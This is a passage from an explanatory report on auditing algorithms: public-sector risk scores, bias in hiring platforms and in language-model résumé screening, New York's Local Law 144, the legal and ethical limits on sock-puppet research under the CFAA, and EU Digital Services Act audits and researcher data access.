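The model failed partly because its training data probably led it to far overestimate how many cases needed investigation. More than half of the cases in that data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cutoff could have corrected the overestimate, but the overestimate does not explain why the bias reversed. The label was also doubtful, since the city admitted that it depended on staff members' subjective judgment. Equal error rates mean less when an error is a disagreement with a caseworker's opinion.

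### Other public-sector scores

Audits like this remain uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of decisions to audit a public employment agency, notes that researchers have written a great deal about government algorithms but independently evaluated few that are in use. Courts can also review these systems, as in 2020, when a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life.

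Auditors may also lack data on the groups they want to compare. The Dutch student-finance agency gave students risk scores from 2012 to 2023. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Proroković, Persson and Snoek (2025) audited the scores of more than 250,000 of these students. Their software looks for clusters of similar students whom an algorithm treats differently, without using data on ethnicity. It found the already known disparity between students with a non-European migration background and other students. This is a useful check on the tool, but finding an unknown disparity would have been a stronger test.

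Much like the hospital's model, a child-welfare model in Latin America predicted a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Officials presented its scores as a child's risk of harm, but *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found that the model estimated how close a child was to a particular administrative intervention. The paper also reports that the model rated children who were citizens high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, probably because many migrant children lacked the identity number that would have put them in the data.

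This was not apparent from the model's published accuracy. The model had an "area under the curve" of 0.94, meaning it would rank a child who later had the intervention above one who did not 94% of the time. When an outcome is rare, a model with such a score can still produce mostly false alarms. If one child in 1,000 is at risk, and a model flags 80% of those children and 5% of the rest, more than 98% of its flags are wrong. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

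Governments can also give outsiders no data to test. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates, and the word "directly" leaves open whether a model helps choose claims that staff then review.

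## Hiring: bias tests of recruiting software and language models

Auditors of court and hospital scores need someone to give them records, but hiring sites are easier to study because they show their rankings of job candidates to any recruiter who searches. Candidates differ in experience, education and many other ways besides gender and race, so an auditor has to estimate where a site would have ranked a woman if she had been a man with the same résumé.

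### Candidate rankings on job sites

For a doctoral dissertation, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces* (2017), Le Chen searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on more than 855,000 candidates. Chen found inequalities on all three sites, which almost always disadvantaged women. The supplement to *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), a later paper from the same project, reports the size of the gaps and how the researchers estimated them.

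The researchers used a regression, which estimates how a candidate's position changes with one feature while the other recorded features stay the same. The features included education, years of experience, how recently the candidate had updated the résumé, and how closely the candidate's current job title matched the search. They had to infer gender, so they entered it as the probability that a candidate was a man. They measured position on a logarithmic scale, where moving from 4th to 2nd counts as much as moving from 100th to 50th.

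Among the top 100 candidates on CareerBuilder, the coefficient for men was −0.071, which means that a man would rank about 5% closer to the top than a woman with the same recorded features (2^−0.071 ≈ 0.95), for example 38th instead of 40th. The researchers ran 12 versions of the analysis, varying the site, the number of results and the set of candidates. Men had an advantage in all 12. It was statistically significant in 11 and never larger than about 5%.

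Some of these versions used only closely matched men and women. The researchers sorted features into ranges, such as 1 to 5 years of experience, and kept candidates with a counterpart of the other gender in the same ranges, city and job search. In Monster's top 1,000, women's average position was 25 places below men's before matching and 5 places below afterward. On CareerBuilder the gap fell from 38 places to less than one.

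Much of the raw gap therefore came from who the candidates were and which searches they appeared in. If women more often appear in searches that return hundreds of people, their average position will be lower even if every search ranks men and women alike. Matching removes that effect, but it also discarded about two-thirds of the candidates on Monster and half of those on CareerBuilder.

According to the paper's abstract, reposted by beSpacific, controlled experiments showed that the sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit factor in ranking. The remaining gap could come from features the researchers did not record, and the regression cannot show whether those features are legitimate qualifications.

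In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) avoided adjusting for qualifications by comparing the top results with all the candidates LinkedIn retrieved for the search. LinkedIn first retrieves the candidates who fit a recruiter's search, then ranks them. If women make up 30% of the retrieved candidates, they should make up about 30% of the top results. LinkedIn published a version of this rule in 2019 and reported using it in recruiter searches. For every *k*, the top *k* results should include 0.3 × *k* women, rounded up or down, so the top 25 should include 7 or 8.

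The researchers subscribed to a basic version of LinkedIn's recruiting service for $170 a month and collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They inferred gender from first names. The inferred genders matched their hand labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked. In searches modeled on real job postings, women were under-represented in the top 25 results nearly every time. The skew almost disappeared by positions 75 to 100, but recruiters start at the top and may never get that far.

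Rounding accounts for some of the shortage in the first few places, since the rule allows a top 3 with no women when 30% of candidates are women. It matters less further down, because the shortfall the rule allows is always less than one person. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or its data on gender may differ from the researchers' guesses. The basic subscription also hides people outside the subscriber's extended network, though the pattern was similar in eight searches where less than 1% of candidates were missing.

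### Customer feedback on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

A site that ranks workers by customer feedback can pass on its customers' prejudices. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, looked for this on TaskRabbit, where people hire help for household jobs, and Fiverr, where they buy online services such as logo design. In late 2015 they collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers and of 9,788 Fiverr workers. Paid labelers judged each worker's race and gender from the profile photo, much as a customer would.

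On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than white workers after controlling for ratings, length of membership, response time and other traits. Their average rating was also lower, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with 3.3. On TaskRabbit, white women had 10% fewer reviews than white men with similar experience. Black workers there had significantly worse ratings, but the averages were close, at 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

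TaskRabbit's search rankings showed no significant gap between women and men overall, but differences appeared when the researchers let the effect of gender differ by race. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.468 lower on the regression's ranking scale and Black men 0.428 lower. Black women scored about 0.40 higher, because the regression added 1.300 for being both Black and female (−0.468 − 0.428 + 1.300). The groups that ranked lower also varied between cities. Hannák and colleagues thought deliberate bias was unlikely and suspected that the algorithm used customer behavior, such as ratings or clicks. On Fiverr, none of the traits they recorded predicted a worker's rank.

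Statistical controls can also hide bias. Suppose customers give Black workers unfairly low ratings and a site ranks workers by rating. A regression that holds ratings constant compares a Black worker with an equally rated white one and finds no gap, although the Black worker had to do better work to earn that rating. A regression without ratings would find the gap, but it would also count real differences in quality as bias. Auditors can avoid this choice by writing the applications themselves, as in the résumé experiments on human employers.

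### The correspondence test returns

Employers now also use language models to screen résumés, and a researcher can submit the same résumé to a model thousands of times, changing only the name. In an early study from 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of comparisons, and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were.

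In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models assess applications for teaching jobs and found moderate race and gender disparities. *JobFair* (2024) tested ten models for gender bias and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was strongest in healthcare.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They created pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They matched the pairs to 6,006 real entry-level job ads, then prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

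Only the pairs with split decisions affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

The table gives the results for five of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favored white names or men, and negative numbers mean it favored Black names or women.

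| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14* | +0.11* |

*Not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, although two of those results were not significant after the correction. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the later models also favored women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

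Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused this reversal by changing how they train models to behave after the initial training on text. This explanation remains a conjecture because the researchers tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after that later training. Many of the commercial models they chose were the smaller, cheaper versions, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family. An employer who lets a stronger model reason about each applicant could get different results.

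The average gap also understates how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences went in opposite directions and canceled out in the average. Some may reflect sensitivity to any change of name, regardless of race. Pairs with two different white names would measure that sensitivity, just as twin accounts measure noise in search results.

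### Why the results conflict

Wilson and Caliskan found that models strongly favored white names in the same year that, according to Gao and colleagues, such a tendency disappeared. But Wilson and Caliskan had models score the similarity of two texts, while Gao and colleagues asked models whom to interview. Developers train chat models extensively on how to answer questions like that one, but this training may not change how a model compares texts.

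A score can also reveal a gap that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. Suppose a model gives one applicant 80 points and gives 79 to an applicant who is identical except for the name. The difference doesn't matter if the employer interviews everyone above 70, but it may decide who gets an interview if the employer ranks 200 similar applicants and interviews ten. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, therefore measures score differences separately from decisions. It also measures whether an agent asks for extra evidence more often for some groups than for others.

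The same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when the screener accepts fewer applicants. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, about 6.5% of the applications with Black names got a callback, so a gap of 3.2 points amounted to 50% more callbacks for white names. If a model accepts 80% of one group, a gap of 3.2 points means that the other group's acceptance rate is only 4% higher. Comparing models with human employers in percentage points alone is therefore misleading.

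Studies also differ in how well they hold qualifications constant. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 test by Veldanda and co-authors that found no detectable bias by race or gender, but its résumés came from real people and differed in education and experience. Those differences could easily have hidden a small effect of the name.

As in the earlier résumé experiments, names may signal social class as well as race. An auditor could separate the two by using several names for each race that suggest different class backgrounds. Discrimination in actual hiring may also work through class associations, so separating them helps more to explain a gap than to decide whether it harms applicants.

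An audit can also find no bias because the model makes little use of the résumé. For example, a screener that accepted everyone would treat all names equally but be useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore tests for competence as well as bias.

### From a language model to a hiring product

Employers rarely rely on a one-word answer from a language model alone. A hiring product may remove names before passing a résumé to the model, add the employer's own criteria, combine several scores and set a cutoff. If it removes names, testing the model alone with different names will overstate their effect in the product. But a school, address or club can still suggest an applicant's race, and a test that changes only the name will miss any bias these details cause.

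Tests of language models on their own are most useful as a warning to developers and buyers. *AgentFairBench* describes itself as a screen before deployment, not an audit of an employer's real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes closer to what a buyer needs to know because it compares general language models with a specialized hiring model on both accuracy and bias.

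Human review may not correct a biased recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races. Even when the bias was moderate, the participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

Lawsuits may eventually provide evidence that outsiders cannot collect about a product. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American companies use, must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

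### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City has tried to get evidence about deployed tools by requiring audits. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The law's main measure is the impact ratio:

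impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool advances 90 of 200 white applicants (45%), 32 of 80 Asian applicants (40%) and 33 of 100 Black applicants (33%). The impact ratios are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.73. Auditors calculate the same ratio by sex and for combinations of sex and race.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet it, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool.

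The ratio does not account for qualifications. In the example, the Black applicants may have had less relevant experience, or the tool may have undervalued the experience they had. The impact ratio covers real applicants but does not show why their outcomes differ. A name test holds qualifications equal, but its applicants are invented. A tool can fail either test and pass the other. If a model accepts 50% of white-named applicants and 48% of otherwise identical Black-named ones, the name has changed some decisions, but the impact ratio is still 0.96.

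For tools that give scores, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it does not reflect the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if men have 18 of the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, the selection rate is 18% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and has to use the measure.

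The law also leaves unclear how much of the hiring process an audit should cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor could test the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it. The choice can change the result, as *Applied and Filtered* found at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a significant difference. But the ratio between women and men was 0.79 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

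### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found that only about 5% had posted audit reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

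The posted audits are probably not typical. About 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results because a published audit showing discrimination could attract lawsuits.

Metaxa's group later examined every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

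In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' 96%, which counts individual ratios, because one audit contains many. If each of 18 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 52% of audits (1 − 0.96¹⁸) would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

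Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and sometimes these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the missing people belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing).

If 40 of 100 known women advanced and another 50 applicants did not state their sex, women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150, if all 50 were women and none advanced) to 60% (90/150, if all 50 were women and all advanced). If men's rate is 50%, the impact ratio would be reported as 0.80 but could be as low as 0.53. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed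 that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% fell below 0.8.

Many audits also revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to come from the same analyses of HireVue's software. An employer with a stricter cutoff could have a much worse ratio than the pooled one. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. One audit used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores, so its results don't show how the tool treats people.

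Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors described trouble getting data and worried that vague rules would let companies choose favorable results. Industry lobbying had also influenced how the law defines the tools it covers. The required audits do not test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy.

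New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticized how the city's consumer and worker protection agency handled complaints and found that its checks on employers' compliance were inaccurate. The law firm warned employers that enforcement may become stricter as a result.

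Metaxa told Penn Engineering that the law has many limitations but is "a start". Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency in a standard format. The agency would publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones, which some employers and auditors have been overwriting with each year's new results.

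## Legal permission, ethics and access to platforms

New York's hiring law requires employers to commission audits, but most algorithm auditors study companies that have not invited them. They often break a website's rules by running scripts or opening fake accounts, which carries some legal risk in the United States. The European Union has given researchers a right to platforms' data, but they have found that right hard to use.

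### Deception without consent

Researchers normally ask people for consent before studying them, but an auditor testing landlords cannot, because a landlord who knows about the test will behave differently. Sandvig and colleagues write that the older audit studies wasted the time of landlords and employers, including those who had done nothing wrong, and set out to show that some of them were acting immorally or illegally. Many of the published studies don't mention telling participants about the test afterward.

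The justification for auditing without consent comes from the Belmont Report, the American statement of principles for research on people. Researchers who follow it weigh risks against benefits, which can mean setting consent aside when society has enough to gain. Sandvig and colleagues think that gathering evidence of serious discrimination meets this standard, but that studying lesser questions does not.

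Their example of a study that went too far comes from Columbia University, where in 2001 a business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming to have got food poisoning there. Some owners became suspicious and complained. The dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress. The professor never finished the study, and it may not have been a true audit, since press reports did not mention random assignment. The letters were no more dishonest than a fake résumé, but an accusation of poisoning hurts its reader far more than one extra job application does, and the study would have revealed only how restaurants handle complaints.

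An algorithm audit deceives mainly software, so it avoids wasting people's time as a housing audit does when someone shows an apartment to an actor. It can still harm other users. People who need work may apply to a fake job posting, and the algorithm learns from the clicks of fake accounts. Sandvig and colleagues considered it an open question how many fake accounts an auditor could run without disturbing the system under study, though they expected the accounts to have little effect on very large platforms.

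Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who had worked on the 2014 audit of shopping sites, planned a study of hiring sites using fake job postings and fake job seekers. They would title each posting "This is not a real job, do not apply", put a similar notice in the job seekers' profiles, and delete everything at the end. They would also pay any fees the sites charged. A university ethics board approved the work. The notices protect real job seekers but make the study less realistic, because a site that detected them could treat the postings differently from real ones.

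Crowdsourced audits can avoid deception, but volunteers cannot easily replace fake accounts in tests of how a site treats two applicants who differ only in race.

### The fear of prosecution

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress wrote those words in the 1980s, before the web existed, and courts later disagreed about whether they covered breaking a website's terms of service. A first offense can bring a year in prison, or five in more serious cases.

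When Sandvig and colleagues proposed algorithm audits in 2014, one of them had recently received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They cited the case of Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years in prison for sending requests to a public AT&T website. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Sandvig and colleagues also found it absurd that it seemed legal to pay a person to act like a computer program but illegal to write a program that acted like a person.

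In June 2016 Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios, Mislove and Wilson sued the US attorney general, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). First Look Media Works, which published the news site *The Intercept*, joined the suit. Sandvig and Karahalios wanted to send bots to real estate websites to see whether browsing habits associated with a particular race changed which homes the sites displayed. Mislove and Wilson wanted to create fake employers and fake job seekers and compare how hiring sites ranked them. This work would break the sites' terms, some of which also restricted what visitors could later say about the site or required permission for research. The plaintiffs argued that a law making such work a crime violated their right to free speech.

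The government replied that they had nothing to fear, but it would not promise not to prosecute them. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect such a prosecution but testified that one was not "impossible".

In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (March 2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed most of the case, largely because Judge John Bates read the CFAA more narrowly than the researchers had feared. He reasoned that scraping a public page does not violate the CFAA because it is just one way of using information that a visitor may already see, and that using a bot does not violate it because the bot does what its owner could do by hand. He found that creating fake accounts on hiring sites did violate it, because an account opens parts of a site that other visitors cannot reach. He let Mislove and Wilson continue to argue that the Constitution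 protected them.

Two years later Bates changed his mind about the accounts. In his March 2020 ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. A person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms the user has a right to enter. Mislove and Wilson would log in with passwords from accounts they had created themselves, so they would not be bypassing a gate.

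Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give poor warning of what conduct could lead to prison. Enforcing them as criminal law would also let every website define its own crimes. And when a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts choose the reading that favors the accused.

Since the planned research was legal, Bates dismissed the case as moot and never ruled on free speech. He left several other questions open:

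- Breaking a site's terms might still lead to civil liability under other laws.
- A company might be able to withdraw its permission by sending someone a cease-and-desist letter, which could make even visits to its public pages unauthorized.
- An auditor might break the law by using false or borrowed business details to pass a check on employers. Wilson had once used borrowed details on CareerBuilder, but promised not to do so in the new study.

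The researchers appealed even though they had won. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* page, the ruling was only one judge's opinion, and no order stopped the government from prosecuting them if it disagreed.

### Van Buren and the risks that remain

The Supreme Court then took up a similar question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had searched a license plate database for personal profit. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. In June 2021 the Court ruled 6–3 that his search did not violate the CFAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the majority called its test "gates-up-or-down". Under this test, it may be a crime to get into a folder that is off limits, but the CFAA does not make it a crime to misuse the contents of a folder one is allowed to open.

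The ACLU read slightly too much into the decision when it treated its victory as confirmed and dropped the appeal. In a footnote, the justices declined to say whether a limit on access has to be technical, such as a password, or can also be set by a contract. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who forbids staff to open the games folder on their computers but does not lock it. A website's ban on fake accounts might work the same way. Much of the opinion suggests otherwise, so a prosecution of academic auditors now looks unlikely, but the Court has not ruled it out.

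Companies can stop an audit without using criminal law, as Facebook showed. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising using a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the 2020 election, according to Flux (2021). They continued their work, and on August 3, 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled their accounts. It accused the project of collecting data by "unauthorized means" in breach of its terms, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021).

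Edelson said the shutdown came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests a motive but does not prove one, because the dispute had already lasted for months.

Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy, in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC objected in a letter from one of its directors, Samuel Levine, who wrote that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) quoted this passage in its own letter to Facebook and asked what evidence the company had that the project had exposed anyone's personal information without consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the two researchers, called the FTC's letter a rebuke.

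The privacy concern is reasonable in principle, since an extension that copies parts of a web page could pick up details about people who never agreed to take part. But Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that the shutdown forced them to suspend their investigations of vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol attack. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project's data also lost access.

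Platforms have also cut official access to data. Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers who lose official access have more reason to break a platform's terms by scraping.

### Paid audits under the Digital Services Act

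The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest companies to open themselves to scrutiny. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that there were about 25 of these by September 2026, and that the EU had recently added ChatGPT as a search engine.

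Under Article 37, each of these companies pays for its own yearly audit. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, which can use it to begin enforcement. The rules call for relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no threshold for how much is enough.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how auditors used this freedom. They compared the public versions of four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG had audited TikTok. The DSA says that people must be able to change how a platform recommends content to them, and bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The auditors checked these duties in very different ways:

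| Platform | Do the recommendation settings work? | Can the platform tell who is a minor? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that they had an effect | EY reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | EY accepted the age that users had stated |
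| TikTok | KPMG could not confirm that the settings had worked throughout the period | KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of an open EU investigation |

EY's test of YouTube comes closest to an experiment, but the public report omits the size of the effect. Recommendations also change between visits even when nobody touches the settings, so an auditor would need a duplicate account with unchanged settings to isolate the effect of changing them. The check on Facebook and Instagram was weaker still, because a setting can be easy to find but have no effect. EY's reports on those two platforms were also nearly identical, although people use the platforms differently.

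KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms passed with evidence that was no stronger. If admitting doubts leads to a worse result for the client, auditors have a reason not to disclose them.

Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for financial records and office computer systems. Auditors using these methods inspect documents, interview managers and watch procedures. This works well for a system whose behavior stays the same, but a recommender keeps retraining on new data. Company documents can also be wrong about what the software does. In an earlier study of TikTok, the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never commented.

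The confidential versions of the reports may describe better tests, and later rounds may have improved. The researchers also work on sock-puppet audits themselves, which they recommend as the remedy. But most outsiders can read only the public versions. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe these annual documents as legalistic and lengthy. They helped build a library that lets people search them with an AI assistant.

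### An outside test of TikTok's ads to minors

Some of the same researchers also tested one of these duties. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, they set up pairs of TikTok accounts in December 2025, each with one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). All the accounts connected through Germany, so EU law applied. Each account spent a day searching for its topic and liking relevant videos, then scrolled through its feed for an hour a day for ten days.

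The accounts received 7,095 videos. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, classified 1,346 as commercial and sorted these into three types. Formal ads are those TikTok is paid to show. Disclosed ads are promotions that their creators have labeled, such as an influencer's paid partnership, while undisclosed ads lack the required label. When two researchers checked 113 of the videos by hand, they chose the same type as the model in roughly 90% of cases.

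To measure profiling, they calculated

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests.

If 50% of the ads shown to the young beauty fan are for beauty products, compared with 20% of those shown to the young fitness and gaming fans, the effect is 30 percentage points.

The researchers found no evidence that TikTok profiled minors for formal ads, so in this respect it appeared to obey the law, at least for users who give their true age. The fitness and gaming minors also saw far fewer ads of all types than the adults they were paired with (5% to 6% of videos, against 23% to 24%), though the beauty minor saw slightly more. But the disclosed and undisclosed ads that reached minors closely followed their interests, with a profiling effect five to eight times as strong as for formal ads shown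 to adults.

The Digital Services Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment for promoting it, so the ban on profiling does not apply when a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly. The researchers want the EU to widen the definition.

The study shows a gap in the law more convincingly than it shows that TikTok targets children with ads. An account that likes beauty videos will get more of them, and many promote products, so the same pattern could appear even if TikTok's software never distinguished promotions from other videos. The difference may matter little to a parent, but a regulator who wanted to end the practice would have to restrict ordinary recommendations or make TikTok detect promotions. The sample was also small, with one account for each combination of age and interest and no duplicates to measure noise. The researchers dropped a fourth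 pair of accounts, interested in politics, because the model classified political videos poorly.

### Data for researchers under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. One, under paragraph 12, requires platforms to let eligible researchers use data that is already public. Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, applicants in the first year faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

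Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public, such as internal documents or the history of what a platform recommended to people. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains that a researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act, which vets the request and passes it to the platform. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to the protection of minors. Bekavac and Mayer note that the DSA neither names nor excludes source code, so it might also qualify.

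The coordinators began assessing applications on October 29, 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that by May 20, 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained any data. A European Commission official said the process was improving. On May 19, the Commission and several coordinators had met with platforms to help get the first requests moving, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

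Some delay was likely with a new procedure that involves personal data and trade secrets. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by people who had spent 18 months in a pilot program with the Commission and national regulators, already warned of significant barriers. Seven months without data can be as bad as a refusal for a study of an election campaign.

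In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers who were entitled to its public data. X's terms of service, for instance, forbade them to scrape it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark and the poor transparency of its advertising among the reasons for the fine. In the United States, a ban on scraping in a site's terms is a risk for the auditor, but in the EU a very large platform can break the law by enforcing such a ban against eligible researchers.

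### Inside access and independence

Many auditors want to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to these alone, called "black-box" access, is not enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary of the argument, auditors also need "white-box" access to the system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information such as its documentation and deployment details. An auditor limited to testing inputs may never try a rare input that causes a failure. A black-box audit can also show how a system behaves without revealing why.

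In the audit of the hospital risk score, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues were able to identify the cause of a difference between Black and white patients and test a remedy because the hospital had opened its records to them. With only the scores, they might have found the difference but could hardly have done more.

However, a company that grants access can also set the terms. According to Carroll (2021), in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, Facebook said it had spent months trying to give three New York University researchers the data they wanted in a way that protected privacy. The researchers refused to give up their browser extension. This makes sense if the aim is to check on the company, because an extension can record an ad that Facebook's own data leaves out. A researcher who depends on a company for data also has a reason to avoid offending it. Solarova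 and colleagues raise a similar worry about paid auditors, calling the problem "audit capture", and mention rotating the firms or funding auditors publicly as neglected alternatives.

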